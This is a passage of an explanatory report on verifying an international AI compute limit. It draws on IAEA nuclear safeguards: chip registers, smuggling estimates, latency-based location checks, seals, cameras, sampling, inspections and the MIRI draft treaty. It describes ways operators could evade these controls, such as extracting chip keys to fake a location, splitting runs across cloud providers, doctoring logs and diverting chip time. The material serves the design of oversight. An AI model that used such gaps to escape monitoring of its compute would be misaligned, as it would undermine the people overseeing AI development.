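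Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates sales largely from chip makers' revenue, without checking serial numbers, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Chip makers book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server builder, so a chip can count as owned weeks or months before anyone switches it on. The estimates exclude unsold stock.

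The estimates contain errors that a register would not have. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* recorded a correction of around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the estimated total, because the researchers had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. In November they cut their estimate of the Ascend 910C chips at a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia from 118,000 to 104,700, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Until owners have to declare serial numbers, outsiders will have to estimate totals and accept some uncertainty, much as inspectors at a plutonium plant do. Their estimates would still be useful for checking declarations. If a state declared 300,000 chips while public evidence suggested it had a million, it would have to explain the difference.

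### Smuggled chips and the limits of export records

US export controls are the closest thing to a real test of chip accounting. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but large numbers have arrived anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so the low end of the range is based on fairly direct evidence, while higher figures depend on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected.

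*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gave an earlier and vaguer estimate of between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips smuggled to China in 2024 alone. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, a figure CNAS called likely unreliable.

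Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. This is a shipper/receiver difference like the one that revealed the leak at THORP, measured in dollars. Epoch calls the gap consistent with smuggling, but it is not proof. Customs offices can classify the same goods differently, and an importer may record a server's country of origin while the exporter records its next stop.

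The median estimate is large enough to matter for a compute limit. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s, so 660,000 could support more than twenty such runs at once.

But this smuggling took place without a register, so it does not show that a register would fail. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the US controls, has records of export licenses and shipments. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these records show what a customer has received over time, not what it holds now, and ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only data centers with a special pre-approved status have to keep such logs, and they report twice a year. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls depend on detecting diversion through third countries but provide no way to detect it. China also never agreed to the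 controls, so it has no duty to help enforce them, as it would under a treaty it had signed. The smuggling is better evidence of how much buyers will pay and risk to get chips.

Avellar and Grunewald propose ten checks that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could carry out within about a year. They rate document tracing and comparisons of a customer's declared use with its line of business as weak on their own, since a moderately resourced smuggler can forge papers or set up a plausible company. They rate video inspections and closer checks on buyers' identities as moderately effective. They give their highest rating to on-site inspections, random return requests and location checks based on signal delay. These ratings are their own judgments, and nobody has tested the checks against real smugglers.

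A random return request depends on a register. BIS would pick a serial number from it and ask the owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff would check that the chip was genuine and send it back. Data centers already swap out failed chips, so removing a few more would be a small burden. Meeting the deadline is meant to show that the chip was in the country when the request came. Someone could still fly a chip from southern China to Singapore or Malaysia in that time, but they would have to find the right one, take it out of a running server and get it through customs every time BIS asked.

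### Locating a chip by its response time

Location checks by signal delay use the same secret key as attestation. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so

greatest possible distance ≈ 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 500 km away. It can't be in Hong Kong, roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds.

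An evader can easily delay a chip's answer to a server, but that only makes the chip look farther away and casts suspicion on it. Speeding up the answer is harder. But if verifiers allow for the typical delays of indirect internet routes when they convert time into distance, an evader with a fast private line could make a distant chip look close. Calculating distance from the speed of light prevents this, but it requires enough servers near the chips for honest answers to arrive quickly. Evaders could also take over one of the servers, or extract a chip's key and have a device in Singapore answer for a chip in China.

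Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is working on its own version, which will reportedly appear first on its Blackwell chips. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it would not detect a chip's disappearance from a warehouse until the chip failed to come online.

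Scher and Thiergart were less optimistic. In 2024 they thought a secure version was at least two years away and might require new hardware. Much of the difference comes from their assumption that a highly capable government would try to break the chip's security, whereas Avellar and Grunewald also considered smugglers and front companies. The tougher assumption is the right one for a treaty between the United States and China. China would also have reason to distrust a system that ran on Nvidia's servers, and would probably want to help run them.

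US law did not require any of this when Avellar and Grunewald published their paper in September 2026. The Chip Security Act would make the Secretary of Commerce require location verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but it will have to start again if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Even if enacted, it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the largest AI data centers are.

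### Owners and renters

A register of who owns AI chips would not show which developers could train models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a compute provisioning audit. Twice a year, the cloud company would report how much computation it had supplied to each large customer, calculated with the hardware formula for training compute. Auditors would check the result against allocation logs and bills. Ansari rates the use of such records as feasible now, because cloud companies already collect them for billing.

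Estimates of computation are less exact than counts of chips. If a customer rents 30,000 H100s for 100 days and achieves 40% of their peak performance, it performs about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. A cloud company that cannot measure the share achieved and assumes 30% will report 7.8 × 10^25, so a run that exceeded a limit of 10^26 will appear to have stayed within it. A customer could also split the work among three companies, each of which would report only about a third of the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud. These measures do not cover developers who own their chips, and the audits show only how much computation a customer could draw on, not what it did with the chips.

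### Chips sold before the register existed

The most serious objection to a register is that tracking every new AI chip from the factory would not account for the chips that already exist. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that there are millions of these and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally.

A limit on training compute is a fixed number of operations, so chips sold before a register began could still perform them even after becoming a small share of all computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the older chips would account for only about 16% of the total two years after the register began. Their share would stop falling, however, if the same agreement halted the production of new training chips.

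Koopmanschap and Barten propose that states declare their existing chips when they join the agreement, and that verifiers compare the declarations with the manufacturers' records. Suppose those records show 12 million chips sold, states declare 11.5 million, and there is proof that 100,000 have been destroyed. That leaves 400,000 to explain. Unlike missing plutonium, each of these chips would have a serial number and a first buyer, so investigators would know where to start. They might still trace some chips only as far as a reseller that has since closed, and the manufacturers' records would have to be accurate and complete.

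Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers using only public data could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents with no named owner, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a very loose one. According to Epoch AI, only two data centers in the world had that much computing power in late 2026. A cluster of that size could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days at 40% of its peak performance.

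To rule out a hidden 100-day run of that size by accounting alone, verifiers would have to trace all but 29,000 (0.14%) of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. If the violator could take a year, about 8,000 would be enough, so verifiers would have to trace all but 0.04%. Manufacturers' sales records might be that precise for chips sold directly to large cloud companies. Verifiers would have to physically locate the hundreds of thousands of chips that passed through resellers and smugglers.

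## Seals, cameras and physical security at nuclear sites and data centers

A chip register is only sure to be accurate on the day someone checks it. After that, verifiers need evidence that the chips are still there, and recounting them every week would be very expensive. Premise 3 is that seals, cameras and sensors like the IAEA's could provide that evidence. They could probably show that chips have stayed in place, but they provide much weaker evidence of how anyone used the chips.

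### Guards work for the state

Physical protection, which includes the guards and fences at a nuclear site, is the responsibility of the state, not of IAEA safeguards inspectors. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force since 1987, requires states to protect nuclear material in international transport and to make its theft a crime. An amendment in force since 2016 extends these requirements to nuclear material and facilities inside the country, and to sabotage. The IAEA publishes recommendations on physical protection and sends advisers to states on request.

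Guards are no help if the government itself wants the plutonium, so inspectors need equipment that neither the operator nor the state can open, switch off or imitate without leaving a trace. The equipment does not have to prevent tampering; a person with pliers can cut the wire on an IAEA seal in a second, but the inspector will find out.

Data centers also have guards and fences to protect the owner's property, but the most valuable thing to steal there may be a trained model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, and a hacker could copy it without entering the building. A state that stole such a model would not need to do the training run that inspectors were looking for. A compute limit therefore depends on good physical and computer security at the sites that hold powerful models, which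 inspectors' seals and cameras cannot replace.

### How a seal works

The IAEA's traditional metal seal has been in use since the 1960s and is no larger than a coin. The IAEA's *small device big effect* explains that the inspector runs a wire around whatever has to stay shut, such as a cask or a room's hatch. The wire passes through a metal base, and the inspector snaps a double copper cap onto the base.

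Each seal has a number and unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the IAEA records before issuing it. On a later visit, the inspector checks the wire and the container for damage, cuts the wire, and takes the seal back to Vienna, where staff compare the markings with the record. A forger would have to copy marks that are visible only when the seal is open. The inspector checks the container because someone could cut a hole in the back of a cabinet and leave the seal on its door intact.

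Sending metal seals to Vienna delays the result, so the IAEA has developed a replacement that inspectors can check for tampering on the spot with a handheld reader. Nuclear Engineering International describes it as a seal of aluminum and polycarbonate with a unique etched pattern. The IAEA planned to expand its use from 2023 and eventually retire the metal seals.

Another type, the COBRA seal, uses a cable with many optical fibers. Closing the seal cuts some of the fibers at random, which leaves a pattern nobody could choose in advance. Inspectors can check this seal on site too.

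These are all passive seals, which need no power. They show that someone opened a container but not when. Active seals have a power supply and can record the time of each opening, so they are better suited to doors that staff have to use.

### Cameras, sensors and backups

The IAEA uses cameras where people and equipment have to move. The cameras take still pictures at intervals, which saves battery power and makes the results easier to review. The right interval depends on how quickly someone could remove the material. Gabor Hadfi, then head of the IAEA's surveillance team, gave the example of storage halls, where moving material requires a crane, so fairly infrequent pictures are enough. A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes will record a half-hour removal about three times. Software picks out the pictures that show movement, and inspectors check whether these match the operations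 the plant reported.

Cameras cannot detect radiation, so the IAEA also installs unattended instruments that measure neutrons and gamma rays, along with sensors for temperature, flow and other quantities.

An operator who wanted to cheat might cut the power to a camera or replace its pictures with old ones of a quiet hall. According to the IAEA (2016), its cameras have protective housings, long-life batteries and three layers of cryptographic protection. Such protection generally uses digital signatures, as chip attestation does, with a time stamp to expose old pictures. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data on its way to headquarters. These cryptographic measures protect a picture only after the camera has taken it, so they would not stop someone from holding a photograph of the hall in front of the lens.

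Using two measures on the same item, such as a seal and a camera, provides a backup if one fails. If each has a 2% chance of failing in a given year and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail that year is 0.04%. Two cameras in the same hall provide less protection because both stop being useful when the lights go out, so the backup should be a device that does not fail for the same reason.

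### What continuity of knowledge saves

Seals and cameras maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that what inspectors verified earlier has not changed. If inspectors measure the contents of 500 containers and seal them, a year later they can check the seals instead of measuring everything again. Repeating the measurements would be slow, and the results would still be imprecise. Nuclear Engineering International gives an uncertainty of 1–10% for radiation measurements on the spot and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis of samples. Some material, such as spent fuel in a closed storage cask, is very hard to measure again.

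Containment also reduces the number of places where inspectors have to measure. *Containment and Surveillance* (2021) describes how the verification agreement between the IAEA, Euratom and its member states uses containment to define material balance areas and to concentrate measurements at key points. If the walls are sound and cameras cover the doors, inspectors can focus on measuring what passes through the doors.

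Seals and cameras are useful only if their record has no gaps. Anna Erickson of the Georgia Institute of Technology compares the record to a chain that is lost once someone breaks the seals or removes the cameras. If inspectors return to Iran, their first goal will be to check whether the seals are intact, according to *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026). With nuclear material, inspectors can often repair a gap by measuring again, at some expense.

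The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The numbers have changed little since 2023, when the IAEA reported 1,376 cameras and 26,000 seals. Sensor figures are older and harder to compare. The IAEA counted about 400 radiation and other sensors in 2016, while the American Nuclear Society reports 1,097 measuring systems around 2020, when the agency monitored 137 facilities remotely.

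### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization in Berkeley, California, published a draft treaty that would apply many of these tools to AI chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to prevent anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and each would have a veto over the decisions of its technical body. The draft divides new training runs into three bands:

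| Training compute | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, apart from exceptions for uses such as medical technology |

For models that already exist when the agreement starts, the draft prohibits further training that uses 10^23 FLOP or more. This separate, lower limit counts only the new operations instead of adding them to the old total.

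The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They chose a cautious number partly because training methods keep improving. They cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. For the same reason, they would restrict research on better training methods and more efficient chips. Runs in the middle band could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors would see the code and data beforehand.

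States would concentrate their chips in monitored facilities to make the thresholds enforceable. Nobody could keep a set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside these facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Chips in different buildings would count as one set if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second connected them or if they worked on a task together.

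Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. This assumes the chips reach half their peak speed in an 8-bit number format, which is faster than the format used for the estimates in earlier sections. But a violator could combine many small sets, and a hundred sets of 16 would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they could work together without losing speed. The draft prohibits such combinations, and the slow links between sets would slow the work somewhat, but inspectors would not be watching those chips.

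The 16-chip limit is so small because the compute threshold is low. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same two-year margin would allow unmonitored sets of up to 1,600 H100s, a limit that would be much easier to police.

States would register all larger sets, with serial numbers where available, within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could watch. A broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified that it had been destroyed. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could usually stay where it was and add tamper-evident equipment. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move to larger sites, but their owners would keep the chips and could use them remotely.

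The timetable in the draft's appendix does not match the treaty text. In the appendix, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, above 1,000 by day 10 and above 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 could take two years, but the treaty text gives states 120 days to consolidate every set larger than 16. The appendix is more believable, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be difficult to find.

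Verification inside the declared facilities would be continuous. Possible methods include resident inspectors, cameras, power and heat measurements, and devices on the chips. If the technical body could not confirm that chips were complying, the operator would have to switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment would continually verify that they stayed off.

Scher and colleagues would keep inspectors on site because they believe that owners could get around remote monitoring with current technology. They expect it to take another two to five years to develop chips that can withstand tampering by a capable state. Their precedents for permanent inspection are American nuclear power plants, which each have two resident safety inspectors, and slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without government inspectors present.

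Military and intelligence data centers could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring equipment. Governments may not agree to inspections on any other terms, but these are also the sites where a rival would most suspect cheating.

Scher and colleagues are open about what their plan would cost:

- People would go without useful AI capabilities, possibly for decades.
- The United States would give up its technological lead.
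- Industry and financial markets would bear costs.
- Verification might leak sensitive information.
- Governments could misuse the powers to monitor training and track researchers, although the authors see a greater risk of authoritarianism on the present course.

They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They do not estimate the total of these costs, but accept them because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and a government that thought the danger much smaller would have little reason to agree.

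### The same tools in a data center

Most of the equipment exists in some form. Its use by international inspectors to control AI hardware is still a proposal.

| Tool | Existing use | Proposed use for AI chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seals and tamper-evident enclosures | Nuclear containers; small security devices that store banks' secret keys | Servers, racks and rooms |
| Cameras | Nuclear sites; data centers, under the owner's control | Inspectors' own cameras on doors and racks |
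| Portal monitoring | Formerly at missile factories; some data centers screen staff for the owner | Checks on hardware entering or leaving |
| Control of network connections | Chips with slower links, sold to comply with export rules | Links too slow for large training runs |

The number of seals would be a problem. A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would need 12,500 seals to cover every server, about half as many as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2025. Staff would also have to break seals often to make repairs. At the failure rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 450 chips would fail annually, more than one a day, and cables and power supplies fail too.

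Sweden expects a similar difficulty at its planned repository for spent nuclear fuel, where casks will arrive almost daily for decades. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, says that attending every time would be too great a burden for IAEA inspectors. Operators may currently apply seals or remove them, but not both, because an operator who did both could open a cask in between. Under the same rule, a data center technician could open a broken server immediately, but an inspector would have to come and reseal it. This would be manageable with resident inspectors, as in the MIRI draft.

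A server is also harder to enclose than a plutonium container, which can stay closed, because a working server needs power, cooling and a data connection. Eight H100s alone produce 5.6 kilowatts of heat. Someone could tamper with the server through any opening for air, coolant or cable, so a tamper-evident enclosure has to detect a probe inserted through a vent as well as a missing screw. The devices that protect banks' cryptographic keys can erase the keys if someone drills into the case, but these devices are small and run much cooler than a server.

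Inspectors could more simply treat a whole hall as the container, sealing unused doors and putting cameras on the others. The cameras would have to take pictures more often than in a nuclear store. A technician can pull a server out of a rack in a few minutes without a crane, so a picture every ten minutes could miss it. Inspectors would need pictures at least every minute, or cameras triggered by movement. In a busy hall, they would also need the maintenance records to tell an ordinary repair from a removal.

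Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of portal monitoring. Inspectors could not enter former missile factories, but they stood outside and could weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. A chip fits in a backpack, so guards at a data center would have to screen people as well as trucks. Chips emit no radiation, but metal detectors and X-ray machines can find them. Screening does not have to catch every chip, because if one got through each day, a count against the register would show 365 missing after a year.

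Network controls are different because they limit what the chips can do. As Scher and colleagues note, training requires much faster connections than inference. Suppose each rack holds a full copy of a model with 500 billion parameters, and its link to the other racks is limited to 25 gigabits per second. Sending one set of corrections, at two bytes per parameter, takes

(500 × 10^9 parameters × 16 bits) ÷ (25 × 10^9 bits per second) = 320 seconds.

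If the training run has a million batches and the racks exchange corrections after each one, the transfers take about ten years. Inference hardly needs the link between racks, because a question and its answer are a few kilobytes of text.

But newer training methods let groups of chips work separately and combine their results only once every few hundred batches. With one exchange every 500 batches, the same transfers take about a week. These methods have other drawbacks, but they greatly weaken the limit, so the MIRI draft would restrict research on them.

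A modest limit on the link speed between chips does not work. Nvidia sold a version of the H100 in China, the H800, with less than half the H100's link speed, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

Inspectors would also have to make sure the limit stays in place, because an operator could run an extra cable between two racks in minutes. Inspectors would need seals on the network ports or cameras on the backs of the racks. These nuclear safeguards tools suit this task well because adding a cable is a physical change, like opening a cask.

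### A sealed chip can still compute

Plutonium in a sealed can changes only through slow decay, which the accounts already include. If the seal is intact after a year, the inspector knows what is in the can. An intact seal on a running server shows only that the same chips are inside, not whether they were used to answer customers' questions or to train a prohibited model. A camera would not help much, since a rack of servers looks the same in both cases.

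A gap in monitoring is therefore worse for chips than for plutonium. The IAEA can often make up for a gap by measuring the nuclear material again, but past computation leaves nothing comparable to measure. Suppose all the monitoring equipment fails for a week at a site with 10,000 H100s. When the inspectors return, they can count the chips, check their keys, and confirm that none is missing. But at 40% of peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in that week, more than twice the upper limit in the MIRI draft. A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the limit in seven hours. Counting the chips would not reveal this computation, so the inspectors would have to rely on the operator's logs or on a second monitoring system that had kept working.

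Switching the chips off removes this difficulty. A chip without power cannot compute, so inspectors could disconnect a rack from its power supply, seal the connection, and return months later with almost as much confidence as they have in a sealed can of plutonium. They would still have to check that nobody had powered the rack another way.

A power meter on the whole building would not be precise enough. At a site that draws 100 megawatts, an error of 1% is one megawatt, enough to run about 1,400 H100s, not counting cooling. Those chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 20 days. Inspectors would have to meter or seal the power supply to each room or rack that was supposed to be off.

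Verified power-off is also expensive. Sixteen H100s cost $500,000 in 2025, so leaving 10,000 of them idle means more than $300 million of equipment earning nothing. Owners might accept that for a few weeks or for a small share of their chips. A rule that kept most of the world's AI chips switched off would come close to banning the use of AI, whereas the MIRI draft aims to keep existing AI services running.

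When chips stay on, seals and cameras can still protect the instruments inspectors use to measure power or network traffic. The IAEA already seals its own cameras and other equipment to guard against tampering. This protection makes a meter's readings hard to falsify, but inspectors still have to work out from those readings what the chips were computing.

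## What inspectors do and how much they must check

The IAEA has a core group of more than 275 inspectors who install seals and cameras, read them, and investigate anything odd they record. Each year the inspectors carry out about 3,000 verifications and spend over 14,000 days in the field, which is roughly 50 days per inspector and just under five days per verification. A staff this small cannot check everything, so its results depend on where inspectors may go and how they choose what to check.

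### The kinds of visit

| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors can go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design information verification | Compare the plant with its declared design | Declared facilities, from construction to decommissioning |
| Ad hoc inspection | Check the state's first report, later changes and international transfers | Any location where the first report or related inspections indicate nuclear material |
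| Routine inspection | Check records and material | Agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities |
| Unannounced inspection | The same, without warning | The same points |
| Special inspection | Resolve doubts that other information leaves open | Additional locations, including undeclared ones |
| Complementary access | Look for undeclared activities and resolve inconsistencies | Any building on a nuclear site, and some places elsewhere |

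Most visits are routine inspections. The IAEA compares the accounting work in these inspections to a bank audit. Inspectors may go only to the points through which nuclear material is expected to flow. Unannounced inspections have the same limit, but an operator who has removed material gets no warning and so cannot return it just before the visit.

On design visits, inspectors look for ways to cheat that an audit would miss. During construction, they check that the declared plans are complete. They return after maintenance to confirm that nobody has modified the plant in a way that would allow unreported activity, and during decommissioning to confirm that sensitive equipment no longer works.

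The IAEA can request a special inspection if it considers the information it has inadequate for its task. The state can refuse at first, but it must comply if the agency's Board of Governors decides that access is "essential and urgent". The IAEA has hardly ever used this power. *IAEA Safeguards: Staying Ahead of the Game* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) identifies five cases. Three took place before 1991, all at declared locations, according to a former staff member. Romania's new government requested the fourth in 1992 to clarify its predecessor's secret nuclear work. The fifth, in North Korea in 1993, was the only one the IAEA had formally demanded at undeclared locations, and North Korea refused. Rockwood and colleagues write that the agency's reluctance to use the power has let it atrophy.

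Complementary access has partly taken its place. States introduced it in the Additional Protocol, which they agreed on after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program. According to the IAEA, inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a building on a site they are already inspecting. At a location the state has not declared, they first take environmental samples, such as dust. If the samples do not settle the question, they can look around and measure radiation. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles this way at three undeclared locations in Iran.

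The IAEA carried out 78 complementary accesses in 2014, according to its own figures (IAEA, 2015). World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* gives 140 for 2017 and 183 for 2018. The 2018 figure was still only about 6% of that year's 3,011 verifications. The IAEA seems to find it easier to use a power that does not amount to an accusation, which is relevant to the design of an AI agreement.

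### How many items to check

At most sites, inspectors check a random sample. They first sort the items into groups that are alike, such as containers of pure uranium oxide pellets. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection*, describe the IAEA's formula for the number of items to check in each group:

n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)).

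Here N is the number of items in the group, d is the number of falsified items, and β is the probability the inspectors accept of missing every falsified item.

If inspectors check n of N items, each item has a probability of 1 − n/N of going unchecked. They miss the fraud only if they miss all d falsified items, which has a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. The result is slightly too high, but *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* shows that it exceeds the exact answer by at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards.

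In nuclear practice, d is the number of items a thief would have to empty to obtain one significant quantity. Suppose a store holds 500 fresh fuel assemblies, each with 15 kg of uranium-235. Five of them contain 75 kg, or one significant quantity. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of five dummies (β = 0.05), inspectors need about

500 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5)) ≈ 225 checks,

or nearly half the store.

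Suppose a data center has 100,000 chips. If 1,000 of them are missing or swapped for dummies, inspectors need to check about 300 chips at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. If only 10 are missing or swapped, they need to check about 25,900 for the same chance.

| Items | Falsified | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 50% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 fuel assemblies | 5 | 225 | 65 |
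| 100,000 chips | 1,000 | 300 | 70 |
| 100,000 chips | 100 | 2,950 | 690 |
| 100,000 chips | 10 | 25,900 | 6,700 |

The last column matters because the IAEA does not always aim for a 95% chance of detection. Lee and colleagues explain that it accepts a higher chance of missing a diversion at less sensitive facilities and in states with more credibility. The United States and China would probably not trust each other enough to accept that higher chance.

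Sampling is therefore good at finding large frauds but bad at finding small ones. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives a similar example, in which checking 10% of a list has a better than 99% chance of catching at least one bad item if there are fifty, but only a 10% chance if there is one. This mostly suits a compute limit, because ten chips are of little use for a large training run.

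Sampling could even work for a single register of all the world's chips. When many items are falsified, inspectors need about 3N/d checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one, where N is the total number of items and d is the number falsified. The number of checks therefore depends on the share of items that are falsified. If a complete register listed 20.2 million chips and someone had diverted 29,000 of them, enough for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP, about 2,100 random checks would probably reveal at least one gap. But the register would also contain honest mistakes. If one entry in a thousand were wrong because, say, a technician had moved a chip and forgotten to report it, the same checks would find about two innocent gaps along with about three from the diversion. Inspectors would have to investigate each gap to tell them apart.

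### When a check can fail

These figures assume that an inspector who examines a falsified item always recognizes it. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which considers how to inspect satellites for nuclear warheads, drops this assumption and gives each inspection a probability κ of recognizing a warhead. If the same is done here, and one failed check does not make the next more likely to fail, the required sample becomes roughly

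n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d)) ÷ κ.

Inspectors would need 250 checks in the fuel store instead of 225 if κ = 0.9, and 450 if κ = 0.5. If κ is below about 0.45, even checking all 500 assemblies would not give them a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five dummies.

A good forgery will pass the same check every time, so more checks of the same kind do not help. An inspector who only read labels could have checked every replica server in the alleged Super Micro smuggling case without noticing a fake. At least some sampled chips therefore need a different test, such as attestation.

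The IAEA deals with part of this problem by using several methods on the same group of items. Lee and colleagues list three kinds of fraud. In a gross defect, most or all of the material is missing from a few items. In a partial defect, less is missing from each of a larger number of items, and in a bias defect, a very small amount is missing from each of a great many. Inspectors need many quick checks to find gross defects and a few very precise measurements to find bias defects.

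A missing chip is a gross defect, and a server with two of its eight chips removed is a partial one. Although an operator can't remove part of a chip, it can divert part of the chip's time. If all 100,000 chips at a site do secret work for 5% of the day, the effect is the same as 5,000 chips doing it full time. Inspectors would not detect this even by counting every chip, because all of them would be in place.

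### A visit to a data center

No inspectorate yet checks data centers for compliance with an international compute limit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors would look at. Together with IAEA practice, the list gives a fair idea of what a visit would involve. For example, a site might declare 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers.

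The inspectors first walk through the building and compare its floor plan, power lines, cooling and network connections with the declaration, much as the IAEA verifies the design of a nuclear plant. The chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts at full power. If the site has power and cooling for twice the declared equipment, the inspectors will want to know why and see where the extra cables go. The reason may be innocent, since data centers keep spare capacity and often expand in stages.

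Next, the inspectors count the servers and compare the total with the register, after allowing for repairs. They also read the chips' identities. If the chips support attestation, software can check all 100,000 of them rather than a sample. The inspectors then look for signatures that do not match the register and for identities that also appeared at another site.

Physical tests do need sampling. Inspectors should draw the sample, perhaps 300 chips chosen at random, only after the operator has handed over its list, so that the operator cannot tailor the list to the sample. They open the servers, look for signs of tampering, and run a short test program to check that each chip is as fast as its declared type. At ten minutes a chip, one team would need 50 hours. The 25,900 checks required to find ten swapped chips would take the same team about two working years.

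Opening a server gives inspectors access to eight chips, but this may save little work because someone who swaps chips may well swap whole servers, as the Super Micro defendants allegedly did. A thousand swapped chips would then sit in 125 servers, and inspectors would still have to open about 300 servers to have a 95% chance of finding one with swapped chips.

Inspectors would check records as well as hardware. Wasil and colleagues would have them study the chips' activity logs and the records of large training runs to see whether the chips stayed within agreed limits and ran only licensed code. Inspectors can compare these logs with records the operator keeps for other purposes, such as electricity bills and customers' invoices, so a cheat would have to falsify all of them consistently. A separate visit to the AI developer could cover its code and documents. Operators and developers with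 secrets to protect would want limits on all these checks.

Finally, the inspectors interview staff. A technician may remember a month when the whole site was reserved for one customer, or know of a room that was locked during the tour. Wasil and colleagues point out that a government could block employees from contacting the inspectorate, so regular in-person interviews would give potential whistleblowers a safer way to speak. Holding the interviews without the employer present would help, but staff might still say nothing if they fear their government.

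According to the same paper, operators will probably try to evade inspections by hiding unauthorized hardware and doctoring logs. The paper also warns that inspectors need the host country's agreement to visit, which may give an operator time to conceal a violation. An operator could easily stop a training program and delete its files, though it would be difficult to move 10,000 chips out of a building overnight.

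### What happened before the visit

An inspection is good evidence of what hardware is at a site that day, but poor evidence of what the hardware did the week before. Nuclear inspectors can detect past work more easily because uranium leaves particles that are hard to clean up completely, as the samples from Iran showed. A forbidden training run may leave a model on a disk, but the operator can copy it elsewhere and erase the original.

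Wasil and colleagues conclude that detecting unauthorized training through data center inspections will probably require chips that keep activity logs. The logs are useful only if the operator cannot edit them. Inspectors could also rerun parts of a declared training run to check its records, but they would not be given records of an undeclared run.

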